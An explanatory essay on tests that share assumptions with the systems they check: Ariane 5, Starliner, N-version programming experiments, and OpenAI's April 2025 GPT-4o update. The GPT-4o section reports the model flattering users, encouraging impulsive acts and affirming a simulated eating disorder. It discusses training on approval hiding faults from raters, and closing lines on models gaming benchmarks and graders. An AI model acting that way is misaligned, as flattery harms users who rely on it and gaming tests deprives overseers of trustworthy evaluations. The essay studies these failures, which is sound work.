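Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, traces the loss to software that served no purpose during the flight.

The rocket carried two identical inertial units. Each had gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the rocket's orientation and speed. The main computer used data from one unit to steer, while the other ran alongside as a backup.

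The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included an alignment program, which worked out which way was down and which was north while the rocket stood on the pad. On Ariane 4, this program kept running for 50 seconds after the units switched to flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

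The alignment program calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the bias grew in proportion to velocity, a hypothetical peak of 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have become 50,000 on Ariane 5. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the bias exceeded the integer's upper limit and the conversion failed.

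The programmers identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that each was either physically limited or well within its limit. This reasoning was correct for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it.

An overflow in a useless calculation need not have mattered, but the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The designers were thinking of random hardware failures, for which a backup is an excellent remedy. If each of two units fails independently on one flight in a thousand, both fail on one flight in a million. But these units ran the same program on the same flight, so a number too big for one was too big for the other. (Separately written programs might have helped,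 although experiments show that these sometimes fail together too.)

The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel and broke up. Leveson points out in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that both units had shut down as their designers intended.

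### The missing combination

The Ariane partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial units, so the tests left it out too, as happened with Mars Polar Lander's missing sentence about 12 metres. The supplier tested the units rigorously, under harsher environmental conditions than expected on Ariane 5, but never ran them through the new rocket's countdown and flight path.

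Engineers did simulate that flight path many times at a separate facility. In these closed-loop simulations, the main computer's steering commands changed the rocket's simulated motion, which determined what the computer received next. The engineers varied the rocket and the atmosphere, and practised recovering from equipment failures. Much of the equipment was real, but specially written software replaced both inertial units.

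The real units were connected to the main computer in some other tests, but as far as the board could tell, those tests checked only the electrical connections and basic communication.

| Test | Real inertial unit | Ariane 5 trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's tests of the unit | yes | no |
| Connection tests with the main computer | yes | no |
| Closed-loop flight simulations | no | yes |
| First flight | yes | yes |

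Sommerville (2000) explains in *Ariane 5 launcher failure* that the simulated units did not overflow because their programmers had no requirement to make them do so.

### Why the project chose simulated units

The project had originally planned to include the real units, feeding them artificial signals in place of the readings from their gyroscopes and accelerometers. It reversed this decision in 1992, for four reasons that Lions records:

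- The units already counted as fully qualified after the supplier's tests.
- The facility could not generate artificial signals precise enough to test the main computer's navigation.
- Engineers could simulate failures of a unit only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might have reduced precision further.

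The board accepted these arguments as "technically valid" but thought the project had drawn the wrong conclusion. It said a system test should also show whether the parts work together for the specific mission, and that it was risky to assume the supplier's tests or past Ariane 4 flights had already shown this. It thought the engineers should have accepted a less precise simulation and demonstrated the guidance system's precision separately, by analysis.

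Two of the four reasons concern precision, and in giving them the project repeated Perkin-Elmer's mistake. Slightly inaccurate signals would have made small navigation errors hard to measure, but they would hardly have hidden the failure of both units half a minute into the flight.

The board said that the supplier would have exposed the failure if it had put a unit on a turntable and fed it acceleration signals for the predicted flight. It said more cautiously that the failure "could have been detected" by including the units in the full system simulations. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software with the recorded trajectory, and it failed in the same way. The rocket had flown normally until the units stopped, so the predicted trajectory should have produced much the same result before launch.

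Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blame the accident on a "reuse specification error" rather than on the tests. They argue that the analysis of the variables was right for Ariane 4, but that the limit on the horizontal bias appeared only in an obscure part of a document. If the programmers had written it into the code as an explicit condition, anyone reusing the code could have checked whether Ariane 5 met it. They add that no project can test everything.

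They are right about the missing condition, and the board also wanted suppliers to state such limits. (Meyer's company promoted Eiffel, a programming language designed around these conditions.) But their last argument is weak here, because the fault didn't depend on a rare combination of events. It appeared on an ordinary flight along the planned path, the first case anyone would test. A written condition would also have helped only if somebody had compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory data, which the partners had agreed to leave out.

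### Starliner's clock

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. It launched without a crew on 20 December 2019, on an Atlas V rocket from United Launch Alliance (ULA), and was supposed to dock with the station.

Starliner set its mission clock from the rocket's. According to NASA, it should have read the time during the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time, but a coding error made it do so earlier. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020) puts the reading nearly 11 hours before launch. After Starliner separated from the rocket, its clock showed that the time for its first engine burn had passed hours before, so the software skipped the burn. Radio trouble delayed controllers in commanding the burn from the ground, and by the time they did, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the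 station. It landed in New Mexico two days later.

This error went undetected because a test ended too early, not because a simulator had replaced the faulty part. Aerospace America reports that Boeing had sent electronics boxes loaded with Starliner's flight software to ULA's laboratory in Denver for a joint simulation of the launch. The simulation ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the burn, which was due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, Boeing's manager for Starliner, said that running the test "for a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error (quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*).

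Boeing had divided the mission into segments and tested each one separately. Mulholland said it did this because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours (Weitering, 2020, *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*). The team considered its shorter tests adequate, and he denied that it had taken shortcuts.

Splitting a long test is reasonable, but every segment after the first needs starting values, including a time on the clock, to represent what happened earlier in the mission. If engineers start an orbital test with a correct clock, as they presumably did here, a mistake made on the launch pad can't affect the test, so every segment can pass even if the whole mission would fail.

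### The emulator with the wrong thruster map

After the clock error, Boeing and NASA checked the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit and found a second fault. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which carries most of its thrusters. The module then fires some of them to move clear of the capsule.

A propulsion controller on the service module coordinated these firings using a "jet map", a table that identifies the thrusters and valves. It needed one map while the service module and capsule were joined and another after they separated. The controller came from an older design, and SpaceNews reports that the documents describing its connections to the rest of Starliner covered only the first map. The software therefore lacked the second, and the service module could have swung back into the capsule and damaged its heat shield. According to The Space Review,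 Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, spoke of "the potential for a catastrophic spacecraft failure".

Boeing had run a qualification test of this part of the software. The real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the service module's thrusters, so the engineers used an emulator. The emulator didn't have the correct map either, and the software passed. If the emulator's makers had relied on the same incomplete documents, which seems likely, this was also a common-mode error.

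By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers reran the separation sequence with it, found the fault and sent a correction to Starliner about three hours before landing. The Ariane board had to argue from a reconstruction that a more realistic test would have found that rocket's fault, whereas Boeing ran such a test during the mission. Boeing could have found Starliner's fault before launch by waiting for the controller to come back.

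### The eighty recommendations

NASA and Boeing set up what they called an independent review team. In February 2020, NASA concluded that the tests missed both software defects "despite their detectability". In March, the team listed 61 corrective actions for those defects. It later added 19 for the radio trouble, SpaceNews reports, for a total of 80.

NASA's *CST-100 Update* (2020) divides the 80 recommendations into categories but doesn't publish the full list, which NASA treats as Boeing's proprietary information. The largest category, with 35, covers processes and operations, such as who must attend reviews. Another 21 concern testing and simulation, including closing gaps in the emulators and running an end-to-end test with as much flight hardware as possible before each flight. The remaining 24 cover requirements (10), software (7), and organisational and hardware changes (7).

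NASA also examined its own role. Steve Stich, who managed its commercial crew programme, said the agency had paid closer attention to SpaceX, the other company building a crew capsule, because SpaceX developed software in a less traditional way. Boeing's methods were familiar and had seemed to NASA to need less checking.

Boeing had completed all the actions by June 2021, according to SpaceNews. The capsule had propulsion problems on its first flight with astronauts, in 2024, and NASA brought it back without a crew.

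### An accurate reading of a different system

Hubble's null corrector and the Mark 14's depth recorder gave wrong measurements of the real mirror and the real torpedo. Calibrating either instrument under the right conditions would have exposed the error. Similarly, comparing Starliner's emulator with the real controller would have revealed the missing map.

The Ariane 5 simulations may have been entirely accurate for a rocket whose inertial units kept working, in which case better calibration would not have revealed the fault. Engineers would have had to ask which real parts the tests included. After Starliner's flight, Boeing began requiring its engineers to specify, before a test, exactly which hardware must be in the laboratory. The same requirement on Ariane 5 would have shown that the real inertial units would not be exposed to the new trajectory until after lift-off.

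## Why a test that shares the design's assumptions misses its faults

Starliner's emulator and the software it was testing both lacked the same thruster map, probably because the people who made them had relied on the same documents. Simple arithmetic shows how much a shared assumption like this weakens a test, and why repeating the test helps so little.

### The chance of a fault after a pass

Suppose a company builds 10,000 systems, and 1,000 of them are faulty. Its test passes every good system but misses 5% of the faulty ones. The test therefore passes 9,000 good systems and 50 faulty ones, so about 0.55% of the systems that pass are faulty.

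Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 faults come from an assumption that the designers also built into the test. The test misses all 300, plus 35 (5%) of the other 700. False passes rise from 50 to 335, and the chance of a fault after a pass rises to about 3.6%.

The company could repeat the same test, or use a cruder test that misses 20% of faults, four times as many as the original.

| Tests that each system has to pass | Faulty systems that pass | Chance of a fault after passing |
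|---|---|---|
| Original test, once | 335 | 3.6% |
| Original test, ten times | 300 | 3.2% |
| Original test, then a cruder test with the same assumption | 307 | 3.3% |
| Original test, then a cruder independent test | 67 | 0.7% |

Nine extra runs of the better test can catch only the 35 ordinary faults, but one run of the cruder independent test catches 80% of the faults that are left, including 240 of the 300 shared ones.

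These figures assume that the tests raise no false alarms and that the independent test's misses are unrelated to the original's. False alarms would make little difference here. If the cruder test also rejected one good system in ten, the chance of a fault after passing would be 0.8% instead of 0.7%, though the company would lose 900 good systems. The third row shows that related misses would make a large difference.

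In general, if a fraction p of systems is faulty, a fraction s of the faults is shared with the test, and each run misses a fraction m of the other faults, the chance of a fault after n passes is

pM / (pM + 1 − p), where M = s + (1 − s)mⁿ

Running the test more times shrinks mⁿ but leaves s unchanged, so M can never fall below s. Even if only 5% of the faults were shared, the chance that a fault remained after the system passed once would be about 1.1%, twice what it would be if the test and the design shared no assumption.

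### Why separately written programs fail together

In the cases so far, somebody put the same mistake into both the system and the test. Two programs can also fail together when nobody has copied a mistake from one to the other.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Some engineers have also proposed testing a program against a second version by running both on many inputs and treating the answer as correct whenever they agree. Both ideas depend on the versions failing independently.

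Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this assumption is too optimistic even if the teams work in complete isolation. Imagine that a large number of programmers each write a version. For any input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those versions that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the programs will receive, the chance that both fail is

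mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what engineers get if they assume independence and multiply the two failure rates. The second, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that 90% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes one program in ten to fail. The mean of θ is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so each program fails on an average of one input in 100. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01² of inputs, or one in 10,000. The variance of θ adds 0.0009, which brings the true figure to 0.001, or one input in 1,000, ten times the rate under independence.

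Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and two separately written programs each have a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fail on the rest. For any particular input, one program's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. But an engineer who sees the first program fail, without knowing the input, can conclude that the input was hard. The second program's chance of failing on it is then 10%, rather than the 1% expected for a random input. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, think real inputs are so unlikely to be equally difficult that separately written versions can always be expected to fail together more often than independence predicts.

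Making the programs more reliable does not make them independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated a hypothetical case in which each version fails on about two inputs in 10,000 and the majority must be wrong less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 were needed with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. Voting can also make errors more likely on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a single version is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

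When one program is used to test another, a wrong answer passes only if both programs give the same wrong answer. Two wrong numbers may well differ, which would reveal the problem, but two wrong yes-or-no answers always match.

### Deliberately different methods

In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended checking a calculation by giving it to separate "computers", who were then people. He thought the check was "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods" (quoted in Avizienis 1990, *Software Fault Tolerance*).

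Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the 1985 model to cover this. Suppose one team uses method A and the other uses method B, perhaps with different algorithms or programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

(mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

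The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example, each program had trouble with 10% of inputs. If the same 10% are difficult for both methods, both programs fail on one input in 1,000, as before. If only half of the difficult inputs overlap, the programs fail together half as often. If a tenth overlap, they fail together exactly as often as independence predicts, and if none overlap, they never fail together.

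If one method is much less reliable than the other, a pair of programs that uses both can do worse than two programs written with the better method. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

The same mathematics applies to tests, with faults in place of inputs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment on two railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The results that counted came from 27 computer science students who looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 who ran tests. The paper uses the proportion of students who missed each fault to calculate how many faults two rounds of checking would miss.

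| Two rounds of work | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Running tests twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, one round of each method beat two rounds of either, even though the testers were slightly worse than the code readers on average. In the second program, the combination did better than it would have if the methods' misses were independent, because the methods had different weaknesses. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. With only eight faults in each program, the exact percentages won't carry over to other software, but they show that a negative covariance can occur.

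### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that would decide from simulated radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They had improved the specification after another institute's experiment revealed ambiguities in it.

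The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project with each other, and emailed their questions. Each had 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs to help with debugging. A finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers generated a different set of 200 for each program, because testing every program on the same set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

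This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. The researchers ran each one on the same million random cases. For each case, they compared the program's 241 outputs with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. If any output differed, they counted the case as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 shared failures if the programs had failed independently. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

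Programs written in different places still failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so by chance the two should have failed together less than once.

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times as a result. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is mathematically valid, but it gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers.

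Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their gold program could share a fault with all the others, which their tests would then miss. Such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion, because it would mean more shared failures than they counted. The problem was more serious in two earlier experiments, which treated two programs as correct whenever their outputs agreed and so could not have detected the common errors that would have undermined the method.

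Voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, it would have cut the rate by a factor of more than 600 if they had failed independently.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), objected strongly, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections and answers them. Because Knight and Leveson chose which objections to quote, the paper may not show the critics' case at its best.

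The main objection was that the experiment had not used N-version programming properly. Avizienis called its method a "casual programming process" and thought a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed UCLA's own published definition of N-version programming. Their programs failed on 0.07% of cases, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27%, although that experiment may have used harder test cases.

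The critics also called 200 acceptance cases inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that these were only a final screening after the students' own testing. The critics also complained that the program was too small, with a six-page specification compared with 64 pages for a later UCLA study of flight control software. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the longer document specified which algorithms to use, which left programmers less room to differ.

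Finally, the critics said that the later UCLA study had produced different results. Its programmers wrote six versions in six languages, and of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But the published papers did not test whether the versions failed independently. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input.

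The UCLA figures may support the other side. After acceptance, researchers found 11 more faults, including another identical pair. The share of identical faults rose from 2 in 82 before acceptance to 2 in 11 after it. The numbers are small, but they fit the 1986 paper's suggestion that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

The reply is convincing on the central question. It also cites a NASA experiment that Kelly worked on, in which 20 programs from four universities led to the same conclusion about independence. The critics were right that one small program written by students can't show how professional aircraft software will behave, but the original paper had made much the same point.

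Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for very reliable systems, experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, engineers need to see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For one in a billion, they would need 4.6 billion. Multiplying two programs' modest failure rates would avoid so large a test only if the programs were known to fail independently, and showing that would take a test just as large.

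### Where shared errors come from

Engineers can rarely measure how much two tests have in common, but they can look for things both depend on, such as a physical principle. The Mark 14 torpedo's depth gear and recorder both relied on water pressure, but a hole in a net showed the torpedo's depth directly. Aircraft designers use the same idea when they fit instruments that measure speed or altitude in different ways. This protects against sensor failures, but Littlewood and colleagues caution that the software processing the different signals can still contain related design faults.

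People working separately can make the same mistake if they rely on the same document. Mars Polar Lander's code and unit tests both followed a specification that left out the rule about 12 metres. Some researchers have had two specifications written independently and compared them before programming began, which can expose a mistake in either one. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in different languages, but one person wrote them all, so the same misunderstanding could have appeared in each.

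Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused the common faults, but it may be difficult in places. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave it to AI coding agents, which wrote 48 programs, and traced many of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The agents wrote in three programming languages, but this made little difference, since Shape of Code counts almost the same number of coincident failures within each language as in the whole set.

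People can also share an error without sharing a document. A programmer who writes the tests for their own code may forget the same situation twice. A separate tester avoids that personal slip, but may still make the mistakes that most people with the same training would make. The students in the 1986 experiment gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson suspect that people who write test data tend to make the same mistakes as programmers, which would explain why extensive testing in another study was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Despite the dispute, Avizienis lists flawed training, manuals and compilers as "fault leaks" that can carry one mistake into several programs, and recommends strict rules to prevent them.

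Shared data can also carry an error from the design into the test. Perkin-Elmer used readings from the same null corrector to polish Hubble's mirror and to accept it, so the final test added no new information. If a rare situation is missing from both the examples programmers use for debugging and those testers use for acceptance, a program that mishandles it will pass both times. AI models trained on much of the same text may share mistakes, so a model grading another may miss its errors.

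## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: evaluations passed while expert testers had doubts

Car makers test a design, change it if the result is bad and go ahead if the result is good. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Karnofsky wishes AI developers could work the same way, but expects that dangerous AI systems may look safer than they are. If so, a good test result would not be enough reason to go ahead.

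### The argument from spacecraft to AI

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, explains how a test can end up hiding faults. In one example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard looks better but customers have the same problems. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they rate highly. This removes some faults, but it also favours answers whose faults the raters overlook. Wentworth doesn't mention Hubble, but Perkin-Elmer's opticians did something similar when they polished the mirror until the null corrector showed no error.

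The comparison with space probes comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, AI that would surpass all of humanity at almost every mental task. They argue that developers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must work the first time they are used on AI that could. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI employee who reviewed the book, gives Mars Polar Lander as an example of a craft that met conditions its builders had only approximated on Earth. The example is weak because the most likely cause of the lander's failure was a software fault, and an engineer exposed the same fault on the ground by pressing a button too early.

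*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) offers a better analogy. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during 11 months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth could not have reproduced those 11 months. Yudkowsky expects the step from today's AI to superintelligence to change the conditions far more than a flight to Mars does. The problem he describes resembles the Ariane 5 case more than Hubble, since the tests may be accurate but apply to a different system.

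Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentions reactors and spacecraft that worked. The same objection applies to any list of famous test failures, because successful tests don't lead to official inquiries. Barak's main point is that AI has improved continuously, so developers should see failures of growing size, and learn from them, long before any AI could kill everyone.

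The book's online supplement, quoted by a commenter under Barak's post, compares testing AI to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town. Good behaviour there is weak evidence of what the colleague would do with a real army. Barak replies that there would be many generations of this colleague, each with more real power, and that they would be very unlikely to all seem perfectly helpful until the last. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later post says the real disagreement is whether developers can learn enough from earlier failures, not whether they can learn anything.

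The spacecraft cases can't settle that question, but past AI failures provide some evidence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) discusses failures in which the check gave the same result as it would have for a working system. In one, a New York lawyer submitted a brief citing six court cases invented by ChatGPT, because the citations looked valid. In another, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that didn't exist, and nothing in the system compared its claims with the airline's real policies. The GPT-4o update is more useful here than the Air Canada case, which lacked a test, because OpenAI ran several tests and still released a faulty model.

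### What changed in training

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), blames too much emphasis on short-term feedback and doesn't mention that some testers had doubts. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin". Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), which Willison compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

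During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate the model's responses on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

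A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins, 7.4 to 5.8. If one change cuts that share to 70%, the honest answer still wins, 7.1 to 6.2. Three such changes would each pass if tested alone, but together they cut the share to 50%, and the flattering answer wins, 7 to 6.5.

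### What each check measured

OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before release, in four main ways.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed datasets covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Not published, but presumably a pass, since a failure can block a release |
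| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in extended use, including whether it fitted OpenAI's values | Some felt it was slightly off |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. As with Mars Polar Lander's rule about 12 metres, nobody had turned this written requirement into a test.

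The safety evaluations mainly considered users with bad intentions, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who only wants advice. The test tasks had not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI judged the update by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used in training. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, it would do well in both training and the test, and adding more users would not have helped. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists a bias shared by training and evaluation among six ways alignment evaluations fail.

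### Why the testers' doubts counted for less

OpenAI uses expert testing, which it calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results from the evaluations and A/B tests. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

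The weight the testers' doubts deserved depends partly on how often testers object to updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's accounts don't give that rate. It also depends on whether the A/B test could have detected the fault.

Suppose that one update in 20 is badly sycophantic, and that testers have doubts about 70% of the bad updates and 20% of the others. When testers have doubts, the chance that the update is bad is about 16%. If only one bad update in ten would do well in an A/B test, a good result lowers that chance to about 2%, and releasing the update looks reasonable. But if sycophantic updates do as well with users as the others, a good result leaves the chance at 16%, and if users prefer flattery, it raises the chance slightly. With a 16% chance of a bad update, it would have been worth holding the release for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers.

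### How users exposed the fault

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, describes one user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. The user had tried only one made-up case, but anyone could see that the answer was bad.

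By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "missed the mark" (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*).

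### How close the case is to Hubble

OpenAI repeated several of Perkin-Elmer's mistakes. Each company judged its product by the same kind of measurement that had shaped it. Each then discounted a source it considered less exact (the other null correctors at Perkin-Elmer, the expert testers at OpenAI). Neither ran a simple separate test to find out why the results disagreed.

OpenAI had more excuse than Perkin-Elmer, because its testers had only a feeling they could not quantify, whereas Hubble's other correctors had measured a large error.

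Sycophancy was also harder to measure than the error in Hubble's mirror. The mirror had a fixed shape, so an accurate instrument would have found the same error every time, whereas sycophancy may appear in one conversation and not in the next. OpenAI found that a model's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A test made of single questions could therefore miss some of the problem, even if the questions were about flattery. Perkin-Elmer's contract specified how accurate the mirror had to be, but there was no agreed limit on how often a model may agree with someone who is wrong, and such a limit is much harder to specify.

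Hubble's error went unnoticed for about nine years after polishing ended, whereas GPT-4o's showed within days because so many people were using it. But only the sudden increase in sycophancy was obvious that quickly. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while, and that the update made this much worse. Restoring the previous version removed the increase, but probably not all of the sycophancy.

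OpenAI could also reverse its mistake in a day, while NASA needed more than three years and a shuttle mission to correct Hubble's optics. But OpenAI could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

The episode gives some support to Barak's view, since a model failed in public, the failure was far from catastrophic, and the developer learned from it. It also fits Wentworth's argument, because training on people's approval produced a fault that a test of their approval did not show. But many users noticed the fault immediately, so training had not hidden it from everyone. In the discussion of Barak's post, one commenter objects that companies respond to such failures with one-off patches and don't fix the underlying problem.

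### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Some of OpenAI's response does look like a patch. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and adjust its training and system prompts to steer models away from flattery. The new evaluations fill the gap that caused this failure, but Wentworth's warning applies to them too. If developers train a model on the same examples of flattery that they use to test it, the model may learn to avoid flattery in those examples and keep flattering people in other ways.

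*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) says the standard response to a benchmark that is no longer useful is to replace it. It argues that oversight systems also need to detect when their own instruments are becoming less reliable.

OpenAI also said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. It planned an optional "alpha" stage in which volunteers would try some models and comment on them before release. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and list known limitations in its release notes, even for small updates.

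The promise to let testers' impressions block a release is probably the most useful of these, because testers can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for. But they will sometimes object to a good model. OpenAI could reduce this problem by recording their objections and checking later which ones were right, which would also show how much weight to give future objections.

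## AI benchmarks and graders that score failures as passes

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o seem to have worked as designed, but none of them measured sycophancy. Other AI tests are themselves defective. A model may pass a task without having the ability it is meant to test, the model may find the answers in the test environment, or the grader may accept incorrect work.

### The agent that did nothing

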